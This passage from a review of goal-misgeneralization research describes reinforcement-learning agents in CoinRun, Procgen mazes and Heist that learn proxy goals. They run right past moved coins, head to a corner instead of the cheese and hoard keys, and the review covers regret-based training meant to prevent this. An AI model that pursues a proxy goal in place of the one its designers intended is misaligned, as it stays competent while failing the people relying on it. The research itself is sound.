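Keshari also found that the result depends on how the agent picks its actions during the test. A trained policy gives each action a probability, and the program can either draw an action at random according to these probabilities or always take the most likely one. In CoinRun, the same networks had a success rate on new levels of 57 percent with random draws and 36 percent with the most likely action. Keshari checked eleven earlier Procgen programs that test agents on new levels, and nine of them drew actions at random without an explicit setting for it in the test code.

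*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes a training penalty that favors simpler functions. With 500 training levels, agents trained with the penalty scored higher on new levels of Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and learned faster in Jumper. The training levels were no more varied, so the improvement came from a change in inductive bias.

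## The CoinRun coin that never moved in training

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so these levels cannot show whether an agent seeks the coin or just goes right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin, and their agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

### Training and test levels

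The researchers used the Procgen version of CoinRun and trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. That many levels is usually more than enough to close the generalization gap in Procgen. The coin always lay next to a wall, and touching it earned 10 points and ended the episode. The network had no memory and took one image at a time as input.

In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, so they had kept their skills, but they mostly went past the coin and continued to the right.

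Langosco and colleagues report the same behavior across ten training seeds. D'Amour and Heller had detected underspecification in image classifiers by looking for disagreement between retrained copies, but here the copies all made the same mistake. Checking only for differences between seeds would probably have revealed little, even on levels with a moved coin. Reward in training did not favor going right over seeking the coin, so the consistency must have come from the inductive bias of the network and the training method.

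### Separating goal failures from capability failures

An agent that falls into lava earns nothing, and so does one that runs past the coin, so low reward alone is not enough to identify a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test based on the agent's trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. It compares two explanations of the trajectory. In one, the policy is an "agent" that pursues some reward function R. In the other, it is a "device" d, a fixed rule that need not serve any goal. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is

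p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions R,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices d,

where η is the probability assigned to each reward function or device in advance. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is greater than p_device, on average, for its trajectories there.

The researchers tried this on a simple grid, using trajectories they constructed. The test gave trajectories that took the shortest path to the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. It gave a probability of about 0.07 to trajectories imitating a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and someone has to choose sensible values of η.

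For CoinRun, they counted two outcomes instead:

- **Capability failure:** the agent dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. They measured this on levels like those in training, where the coin is usually at the end.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. They measured this on levels with randomly placed coins.

The two rates can't be added together because they come from different kinds of level. An agent that dies on a test level before reaching either the coin or the end counts toward neither rate.

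*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition. The system must also be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little more training or a better prompt would make it perform the task well. Under this definition, an agent that could not jump back to a coin it had passed would be showing a capability failure. The CoinRun counts don't measure this capability directly, although an agent that can cross a whole level full of enemies probably has most of the skills it needs.

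### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often a policy would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed it less often than that, even when the coin had never moved in training, so seeing the coin may have slightly influenced what they did.

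Two other groups made similar comparisons and found little sign of such an influence. Shah and colleagues trained their own agent with the coin in a fixed place and tested it with the coin elsewhere. The agent's average reward was nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 *CoinRun* levels and tested it on 50,000 others in which the coin had been moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.1 percent of the test levels. A simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right collected it in 55.5 percent. The difference is too large to come from the random choice of levels, given how many were tested. However, the trained agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, and the researchers think this could explain its advantage. Without the comparison, a 59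 percent success rate might have suggested that the agent was seeking the coin but was bad at reaching it. In one of their examples, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin is in plain view behind the agent.

### Tests of the critic and the policy

Going right is one proxy that fits this behavior, but the agents might instead have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, which appeared beside the coin in every training level. Langosco and colleagues therefore examined both the policy and the critic, which shared the layers that process the image.

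The researchers first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a coin made no detectable difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they caution that these maps do not rule out some role for the coin.

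A critic might learn this because, in training, the wall was as good a sign of approaching reward as the coin beside it. Progress through the level also matters because an agent near the end has fewer chances left to die. Delay matters less because, with the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 90 percent of its value (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. A policy that moved toward the position with the highest estimate would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. If it had even a 3 percent chance of stopping each time, 114 passes in a row would have been unlikely.

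Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. The critic guides the policy during training but does not choose actions afterward, so the two can learn different goals. The researchers warn that a policy could learn a proxy goal even if its critic had learned the intended one.

The wall test is strong evidence against a policy that seeks the wall and stays there. But every successful training episode ended when the agent reached the coin, so the agent never had to decide what to do after arriving. Training gave it no reason to stop, and its behavior beyond the wall may just be a continuation of what it had always done.

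### Coin detectors in an earlier network

These results seem to conflict with a 2020 interpretability study of a CoinRun network. The network had features that responded to coins, and its estimate of success rose when a background shape looked like a coin.

The networks are not directly comparable, because the 2020 network trained on a different version of the game and for about ten times as many steps. The rise in its estimate was also a single brief event, while Langosco and colleagues averaged over hundreds of images. And the misleading shape was next to a wall, where a coin would normally be. A feature that detects coins partly from their surroundings could respond there and do little when a coin lies in the middle of a level.

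A network can detect coins without its policy seeking them. The team that moved the coins also tested the 2020 network on those levels, and it ran to the end just as their own agents did. Finding a coin feature was therefore not enough to predict what the agent would do when the coin was moved.

### Variation as a precondition for the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires a training environment varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but differs from it later. Without enough variety, an agent tends to memorize a series of actions that fails as soon as the level changes, so it does not get far enough to pursue any goal.

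If this is right, broad variation changes the kind of failure to expect. Networks that train on more CoinRun levels are better at completing new ones when the coin is in its usual place, but they would also be better at reaching that place when the coin is somewhere else.

The argument is convincing for new layouts, mostly because the researchers count an agent as pursuing a wrong goal only if it remains competent, and an agent that has only memorized old levels cannot be competent on unfamiliar ones. They did not train agents on smaller sets of levels and then move the coin, which would have shown how much variety is needed. The amount needed probably depends on what changes after training. If someone moved only the coin in a memorized level, the agent could reach the end by repeating its old moves, and it would look exactly like an agent that had learned to go right.

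Langosco and colleagues stress that an agent could still learn the intended goal when both conditions hold. They expect inductive bias to favor a proxy when it is simpler to learn or brings more frequent feedback. Going right is probably simpler than reaching the coin, since the agent doesn't have to find a small yellow object in the image. They compare learning a proxy with human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food or love than about having as many children as possible.

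They also consider a goal failure potentially worse than a capability failure, because a competent agent can do more damage. CoinRun doesn't show this, since an agent that runs past the coin and one that dies both score zero. Shah and colleagues found evidence for it in a different game, where an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that chose wrong spheres, the agent kept following it and scored far worse than an agent acting at random.

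### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with between 0 and 20 percent of coins placed at random to see how much variation in the coin's position would prevent the failure. Placing just 2 percent at random cut goal misgeneralization to roughly a third of its rate with a fixed coin, and higher percentages reduced it further. The one-third figure is approximate because the researchers plot the rates without stating them.

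With the usual 100,000 training levels, 2 percent is about 2,000 levels. An agent that went right would have lost very little by ignoring them. If it collected about 59 percent of moved coins by accident, as the agent trained by Armstrong and colleagues did, its average loss per episode would be

0.02 × (1 − 0.59) × 10 ≈ 0.08 points,

or less than 1 percent of the maximum score. Such a small loss could be enough because seeking the coin costs nothing on the other 98 percent of levels.

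The comparison also shows that the kind of variation matters. Agents trained with a fixed coin saw a huge number of layouts but did not learn to seek the coin. Varying the coin's position in a small share of levels was much more effective. Langosco and colleagues conclude that "diversity of a different sort is needed."

In this experiment, however, the agents had trained on some levels like the test levels. The improvement shows that an agent can learn to cope with a feature once training varies it, but is little evidence about features that stay constant, such as the coin's appearance. A later section covers *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which examines what happens when levels that reveal the intended goal are even rarer.

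### A replication with coins near the end

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. They drew training levels from a pool of about 100 million and averaged their results over ten training seeds. For each seed, they kept the version that earned the most reward in evaluations during training, then tested it on 1,000 episodes.

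When the coin stayed in the same place throughout training, the agents again learned to go to the end of the level. Videos on the project's *coinrun videos* page show an agent that dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end without the coin and earns nothing before time runs out. The failure therefore does not depend on the network or algorithm that Langosco and colleagues used, and memory did not prevent it.

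Shah and colleagues then placed the coin at a random horizontal position within a range that always included the end of the level, and varied how far back the range extended. The coin dropped from there until it landed on something solid. When the range covered only the last 20 percent of the level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the test levels.

The two experiments varied the coin's position in nearly opposite ways. In the 2 percent condition, few training levels had a moved coin, but those coins could be anywhere the agent could reach. In the replication, most coins lay a short distance before the end of the level. An agent that always ran right could miss those coins and lose reward, even though they had moved only a little.

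The agents' learned behavior also worked for coins in the first 80 percent of the level, where no coin had appeared in training. This is evidence that variation can help beyond the range that training covers, at least for the feature that varied. One likely reason is that the screen scrolls with the character, so a coin in view looks much the same wherever it is in the level. The result may not carry over to other games. In the mazes described in the next section, agents kept relying on location until the training range was quite large.

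The repair was easy because the researchers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues say the main difficulty with adding variety is anticipating every kind that will matter before the system is used. They point out that people often fail at this even in image classification, and they expect it to be harder for features that stay fixed throughout training because the world has not changed.

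### Other information about the intended goal

Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked, claims that its proprietary algorithm, ACE, can resolve the ambiguity using 50 levels with moved coins and no reward. The company says ACE produces two possible reward functions, and a person chooses between images that represent them. Armstrong and colleagues report that an agent then trained on the chosen function collected the coin in 71.7 percent of test levels, compared with 59.1 percent for the standard agent.

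CoinRun shows that this failure can happen but gives little indication of how common such failures are. Langosco and colleagues built test levels to separate the coin from the end of the level, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail. They suggest measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause a goal failure when they change.

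*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing an agent's training pipeline is enough to predict which goal it will pursue in a new environment, including when training consists of several stages with different goals. The researchers trained agents with more than 100 pipelines and tested each in over 250 environments outside its training distribution.

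## Mazes with ambiguous goals

In CoinRun, a small amount of variation in the coin's position removed most of the ambiguity about the goal. Langosco and colleagues ran three further experiments in other Procgen games, each with a different feature held constant. In one, they varied that feature over increasingly wide ranges, and the agents gave up the proxy much more slowly than in CoinRun.

### Cheese in one corner

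In Maze, a mouse starts at the bottom left and earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. The generator builds a new maze for each level, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and normally puts the cheese in a random place. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the top right corner of every training maze. When they then tested the agent with cheese in random places, it went to the corner instead of the cheese.

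They also trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region in that corner, with sides ranging from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. Even a 16 by 16 region covers only 41 percent of the largest mazes (256 of 625 squares).

The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because an agent that walks to the corner will often miss the cheese once the region grows. But an agent could also walk toward the corner and start looking for cheese only when it gets close. In training, this second policy would find the cheese every time and lose very little time. Enlarging the region penalizes agents that stop at the corner, but it never puts cheese outside the region, which would penalize the second policy. A larger region also requires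 the agent to find cheese from farther away, which may be why location eventually matters less.

In CoinRun, by contrast, placing coins over the last 20 percent of the level was enough. The results may differ because the maze agent sees the whole maze at once instead of a scrolling view, so it can always use the corner as a landmark.

### Inside a network trained on a 5 by 5 region

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the network from this series that was trained with cheese in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They tested it on 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them. Few of these successes can have been accidents like those in CoinRun, because the cheese was not on the way to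 the corner.

Whether the agent went to the cheese depended on the maze. Always guessing that it would do so gives 71.4 percent accuracy, and the researchers raised this to 82.4 percent by using three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go to the cheese the longer each distance was. The distance from the corner was the most informative. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9 percent, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than 1 percentage point.

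An agent that maximized only reward would ignore the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, since it cannot walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby prompts the agent to pursue it. This evidence is weak, because the effect of straight-line distance was absent or reversed in 4 of the 13 networks they compared, whose training regions ranged from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15.

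In all 13 networks, the agent was less likely to pursue the cheese when either of the other two distances was larger. The networks trained with the cheese in a single square or a 2 by 2 region never pursued cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares. A 3 by 3 region was enough for the agent to sometimes pursue distant cheese, but even a 15 by 15 region did not remove the influence of the corner. Each region size had only one network, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

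Mini and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that detect cheese. One of the network's middle layers has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that works roughly like a map of the image. In 11 channels, the high numbers appeared where the cheese was. To test whether these channels influenced the agent, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent.

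Raising a single number in one of these channels often sent the agent to the matching place in the maze, as if the cheese were there. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must detect cheese too.

The 2020 CoinRun network could detect coins but did not go to them when they were moved. This maze network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Training had not required it to consistently pick one, because the two were always close together. There may therefore be no single answer to which goal an agent has learned, even for one trained network.

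*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, suggests that the failure may come from specific channels that are unreliable in unfamiliar mazes. If so, the mouse may sometimes pass the cheese because the network has not detected it, which is closer to a capability failure. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies mazes with several targets and attributes the agent's choice mainly to regions of strongly negative activity that become more positive as the agent collects things, rather than to specialized channels. Networks trained on other tasks may therefore represent goals differently.

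### More keys than chests

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist, the Procgen game with locked doors. The agent collects keys, uses one key to open each chest, and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

An agent in a level with K keys and C chests can open at most min(K, C) chests. For example, in a training level with 3 keys and 6 chests, it needs every key to open the maximum of three chests. In a test level with 6 keys and 3 chests, the maximum is still three, but the agent needs only three of the keys. A policy that collects every key therefore does well in training but wastes time in the test.

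The agents routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally, an agent tried to reach the keys pictured in its inventory display and spent the rest of the episode doing so while chests remained closed. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They think this goal may have been easier to learn because keys offer more frequent feedback than chests, although picking up a key earned no reward by itself.

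The ratio of keys to chests never varied in training, which is easy to overlook when listing what a generator changes. The maze layout could be new every time without leaving any spare keys. A few training levels with spare keys would have penalized hoarding only mildly, because discounting reduces the next chest's value by only about 5 percent over a 50-step detour.

A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, discusses a similar example, in which an agent scored points by collecting apples and used shields to survive monsters. It trained in short episodes where monsters were always a threat, so shields were always useful. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone.

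### A yellow gem and a red line

The cheese and key experiments each had a clear intended goal, but the remaining experiment by Langosco and colleagues has no obvious right answer. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each maze, and then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

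This is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to find lines, but correct behavior if the designer wanted it to find yellow things. The training reward was the same in both cases, as it was for the yellow key in the introductory example.

However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed a flaw in the test, which they describe in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The program shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent sees it, which leaves 2 or 3 pixels for each square in the largest mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, lines disappeared completely about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time.

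A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent has no preference for color or shape. It goes to whichever object it can see, and picks one at random if it sees both or neither. It will then reach the gem with probability

1/2 + (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.65,

where 0.8 and 0.5 are the chances that the gem and the line are visible. The disappearing lines could therefore explain part of the preference for the gem, but probably not a rate of 89 percent.

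### Over a thousand retrained agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the game to study this preference. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares and had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colors that stayed visible in the smaller image. A training run took 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents.

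Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. The researchers tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels and recorded which object it reached first. They also timed it, to distinguish a change of goal from a loss of skill. A trained agent needed about 4 steps, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. Agents stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20 percent of the time, so the researchers treated a rate of 80 percent as a full preference.

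The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Most agents remained skilled at reaching the object they chose.

The explanation lies in how computers store color. An image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. Against a black background, the objects therefore appear in these channels:

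| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

An agent can earn full reward by finding the yellow line with the red channel, the green channel or both, so its choice of channel is arbitrary. An agent that uses only green cannot detect a red line, so when the choice is between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and appears to prefer color. If the line is green instead, the agent can detect both objects. In the green channel, the line looks exactly like the one in training, so the agent may choose it and appear to prefer shape.

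To test this explanation, the researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents divided roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Those that favored the green line also tended to favor the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), less than the researchers had expected.

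Some results do not fit the overall pattern. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as color. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where the goal appears only in the red channel. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, since a yellow line looks identical to a red one in that channel. Instead, about half chose each, and the researchers could not explain why. Perhaps some agents had learned to look for something that was red and not green.

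The backgrounds also affected the result. In the first experiment, which used the game's usual textures, far more agents preferred the green line to the gem than preferred the red line to the gem. With black backgrounds, this difference nearly disappeared. The researchers think the textures made some color channels more useful than others, because their colors are unevenly spread across the three channels. Random backgrounds thus seem to have influenced which cue the agents learned, even though they gave no information about whether the goal was a color or a shape. Here broad variation shifted the inductive bias, but not in a direction that a designer would particularly want.

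The largest experiment used 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels. The researchers tested them on 11 pairs of objects and searched for unusual behavior. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. With 1,000 levels per measurement, differences this large are unlikely to be noise, even though a search through thousands of measurements is bound to find some extremes. The researchers would probably have missed these two agents if they had tested only a handful of seeds.

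### Agreement and disagreement between seeds

Disagreement among agents trained the same way is direct evidence of underspecification. The 100 agents all learned to reach yellow lines under the same procedure, then made different choices between a green line and a yellow gem. If training had allowed only one solution, changing the seed could not have produced several. Retraining with different seeds is a useful test even when nobody knows in advance which features are ambiguous.

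Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because inductive bias can lead every run to the same solution even when several exist, as it did with the ten CoinRun seeds. Researchers can find out whether training was ambiguous by asking whether a policy with a different goal would have earned as much reward.

Agents can also agree on one test and differ on another. With textured backgrounds, the 100 agents mostly agreed when choosing between a red line and a yellow gem, but they differed much more when the line was green. If the researchers had tested only the red line, a preference for color would have looked like a stable property of this kind of network.

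*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* offers a possible reason why inductive bias sometimes strongly favors one goal. It conjectures that a simple goal takes fewer of a network's parameters to specify. The remaining parameters can then take more settings that produce the same goal, so training is more likely to find one. The post proposes training a few hundred copies of a network to see which solutions they learn, much as Ramanauskas and Şimşek later did. Their results are compatible with the conjecture. Going right is probably simpler than finding a coin, while the red and green channels are about equally simple, so the random seed has more influence on which channel the network learns to follow. A comment on the post suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than simplicity.

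### Shape, color and the order of training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* directly studied the effect of training order. Its agents learned to reach an object of one color and shape, such as a red cross, in a new 8 by 8 maze each episode. Some agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had colors or shapes absent from training.

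Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored the objects for each agent using its choices on some of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted which object it chose more often in 90 percent of the other pairs. Training had never required the agents to choose between two such objects.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. Each square of the maze was about 16 pixels across in the agent's image, so shapes were much easier to see than in the largest Procgen mazes. Visibility cannot fully explain the difference, because the squares in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes were nearly as large. The colors and the training setup also differed. Whether color or shape influences a network's choices more evidently depends on details that have little to do with what its designer wants.

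Agents trained on one object and then another remained attracted to features of the first, even when the second did not share them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to rely on it more and learned less about the second object's new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring can earn reward in the second stage by continuing to go to red things, so it gains little by learning about rings. Changing the shape while keeping the color constant would make such an agent rely more on color.

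The researchers also built a simple model to predict these preferences from the training history. It gives each object a value, which is the sum of contributions from its color and its shape. Training raises the value of the goal to a fixed level V, and features that the network learns more readily take a larger share of the increase. In the simplest case, with all values starting at zero and no confusion between features, the model gives

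value of an object with only the same color = V × a²/(a² + b²),

value of an object with only the same shape = V × b²/(a² + b²),

where a and b measure how readily the network learns that color and that shape. If b is twice a, an object with the right shape gets 80 percent of the goal's value, and one with the right color gets 20 percent. These numbers describe the inductive bias that decides between color and shape when the reward does not.

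The full model has 57 parameters, which the researchers fitted to 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it predicted the preferences of agents trained on two objects more accurately than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. However, the researchers trained only one agent for each training history, so they could not measure how much preferences vary with the random seed.

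## Training when levels that reveal the goal are rare

Moving the coin in 2 percent of CoinRun training levels cut goal misgeneralization to about a third of its usual rate. A designer who doesn't know that the coin's position matters may produce far fewer such levels, perhaps one in ten thousand. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, examines how rare these levels can be before ordinary training fails to teach the intended goal, and whether training works better when a program searches for them.

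### Distinguishing levels and their share

The researchers compare an intended goal with a proxy goal, each written as a reward function. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal.

Suppose the intended goal is for a mouse to find the cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse can walk to the corner and stay there, which satisfies the proxy but earns no reward. The definition requires only one such policy because another corner-seeking mouse might happen to walk over the cheese on its way, and training on that level would not penalize that mouse.

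The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. Goal misgeneralization is most worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the original CoinRun experiment, α was 0.

### Why a high average return permits the wrong goal

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the researchers assume that it may produce any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1.

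By their Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, training could produce a policy that, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy goal but falls more than βC short of the best intended return.

To prove this, they construct a policy that pursues the proxy on every level and loses more than C on each distinguishing one. On the other levels it loses nothing. Since it can't lose more than 1 on any level,

average loss in training ≤ α × 1 ≤ ε,

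average loss in deployment > β × C.

For example, suppose α = 0.005, ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9. The policy then loses at most 0.005 in training, which is within the tolerance, and more than 0.9 in deployment.

The theorem shows that such a policy can count as a success of training. Whether a real network would learn it depends on inductive bias, which the researchers deliberately leave out. Nobody knows the value of ε for a real training run, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how many distinguishing levels are enough.

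### Minimizing the worst regret

The alternative is to judge a policy by the level where it does worst compared with what was possible there. If G(π, θ) is the regret of policy π on level θ, the objective is to find

the π that minimizes max G(π, θ), with the maximum taken over all levels θ.

This objective, called minimax expected regret, resembles a game in which an adversary picks the levels where the policy has the most regret, and the policy then improves on those levels. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose mazes with the cheese far from the corner until ignoring it earns less reward than seeking it.

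Theorem 2 states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average return is within ε of the best for every deployment distribution over the same set of levels. This holds because, when the policy can see which level it is in, one policy can play every level optimally, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels.

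The share α does not appear in this result because the adversary may choose any level in the set, however rare in ordinary training. Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best on every possible distribution must nearly minimize worst-case regret. If the adversary is imperfect, the guarantee weakens by the size of its error.

The guarantee weakens further when the agent cannot tell levels apart. The robot in the earlier example cannot distinguish a slippery floor from a rough one, so any single speed it chooses leaves it with regret on one of them. The adversary can concentrate on these floors, and training then puts no pressure on the policy to reduce its regret on other levels below the amount it has here.

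Theorem 2 also covers only the specified set of levels, so it does not rule out a proxy goal that earns full reward on all of them.

An adversary that selected levels for low returns would not work as well, because some levels have no solution. The researchers tried this in mazes where walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese. Unsolvable mazes filled about 80 percent of the adversary's collection for most training distributions, although they made up only about 18 percent of the mazes with cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Selecting for high regret avoids this problem in principle, since every policy has zero regret on a level where no reward can be earned.

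But low regret does not measure safety. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing an agent with the best possible one cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a catastrophic one. They propose comparing the agent's result with what would happen if nobody deployed it. By that standard, a mouse that sits in the corner does no harm, because its return is zero, the same as if there were no mouse.

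### Three small games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three games adapted from the mazes of Langosco and colleagues. Each maze is 13 by 13 squares, and each square that doesn't hold an object has a 25 percent chance of being a wall. The agent sees the whole maze as a set of grids, or channels, that mark the positions of walls, the mouse and each kind of object.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
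|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

The labels are approximate. Randomly placed cheese occasionally lands in the corner, for example, and in Keys and Chests the best order for collecting things depends on the layout.

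In Cheese on a Dish, an episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish. The two goals would be symmetrical if the agent saw both objects the same way, so the researchers marked the dish in six channels and the cheese in one. This gave the network an inductive bias toward the dish.

They varied α from 0.001 to 10 percent, and also trained some agents on no distinguishing levels and others on only distinguishing levels. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

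To rule out capability failures, the researchers checked that the agents did well on ordinary levels and that low-scoring agents in the cheese games were reaching the corner or the dish instead. In Keys and Chests, they measured how many keys the agent carried.

### Results with randomly drawn levels

With domain randomization, agents in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests pursued the proxy unless about 10 percent or more of the training levels distinguished it from the true goal. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 percent was enough.

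The 2 percent that helped in CoinRun lies between these values, but Langosco and colleagues tried nothing between 0 and 2 percent, so a smaller share might also have helped. They also counted how often agents ran past the coin, whereas the maze results are average returns. These results therefore do not suggest a general threshold.

With 1 percent distinguishing levels, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 reward per episode on average in either cheese game. This loss was enough to correct the agents that trained with a dish but not those that trained with the cheese in the corner, so the size of the loss does not explain the difference between the two games.

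The researchers also tested the effect of inductive bias by changing the number of channels that marked the dish while keeping the levels the same. With one channel, agents were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. With more channels, domain randomization was much more likely to fail. The share of distinguishing levels an agent needs therefore depends on how its observations are encoded, as well as on what the generator varies.

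Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1 percent, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, because more training should reduce ε. With rarer distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match the results of most of the regret-based methods after 200 million steps.

### How PLR and ACCEL choose levels

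In practice, it isn't possible to search every level for the one with the most regret, so two existing methods approximate the adversary by keeping a collection of levels on which the agent seems to do much worse than it could.

Prioritized level replay, or PLR, works as follows in the version that the researchers used:

1. The program draws a batch of levels at random from the ordinary training distribution.
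2. The agent plays them without learning from them, and the program estimates its regret on each.
3. The program keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a collection of 4,096.
4. In about a third of the rounds, it instead draws levels from the collection, favoring those with high regret. The agent trains on these, and the program updates their estimates.

As the agent improves on a level, its regret there falls and other levels replace that level in training. PLR was not designed to correct wrong goals. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) reports that an earlier version of PLR significantly reduced the generalization gap in 7 of the 16 Procgen games.

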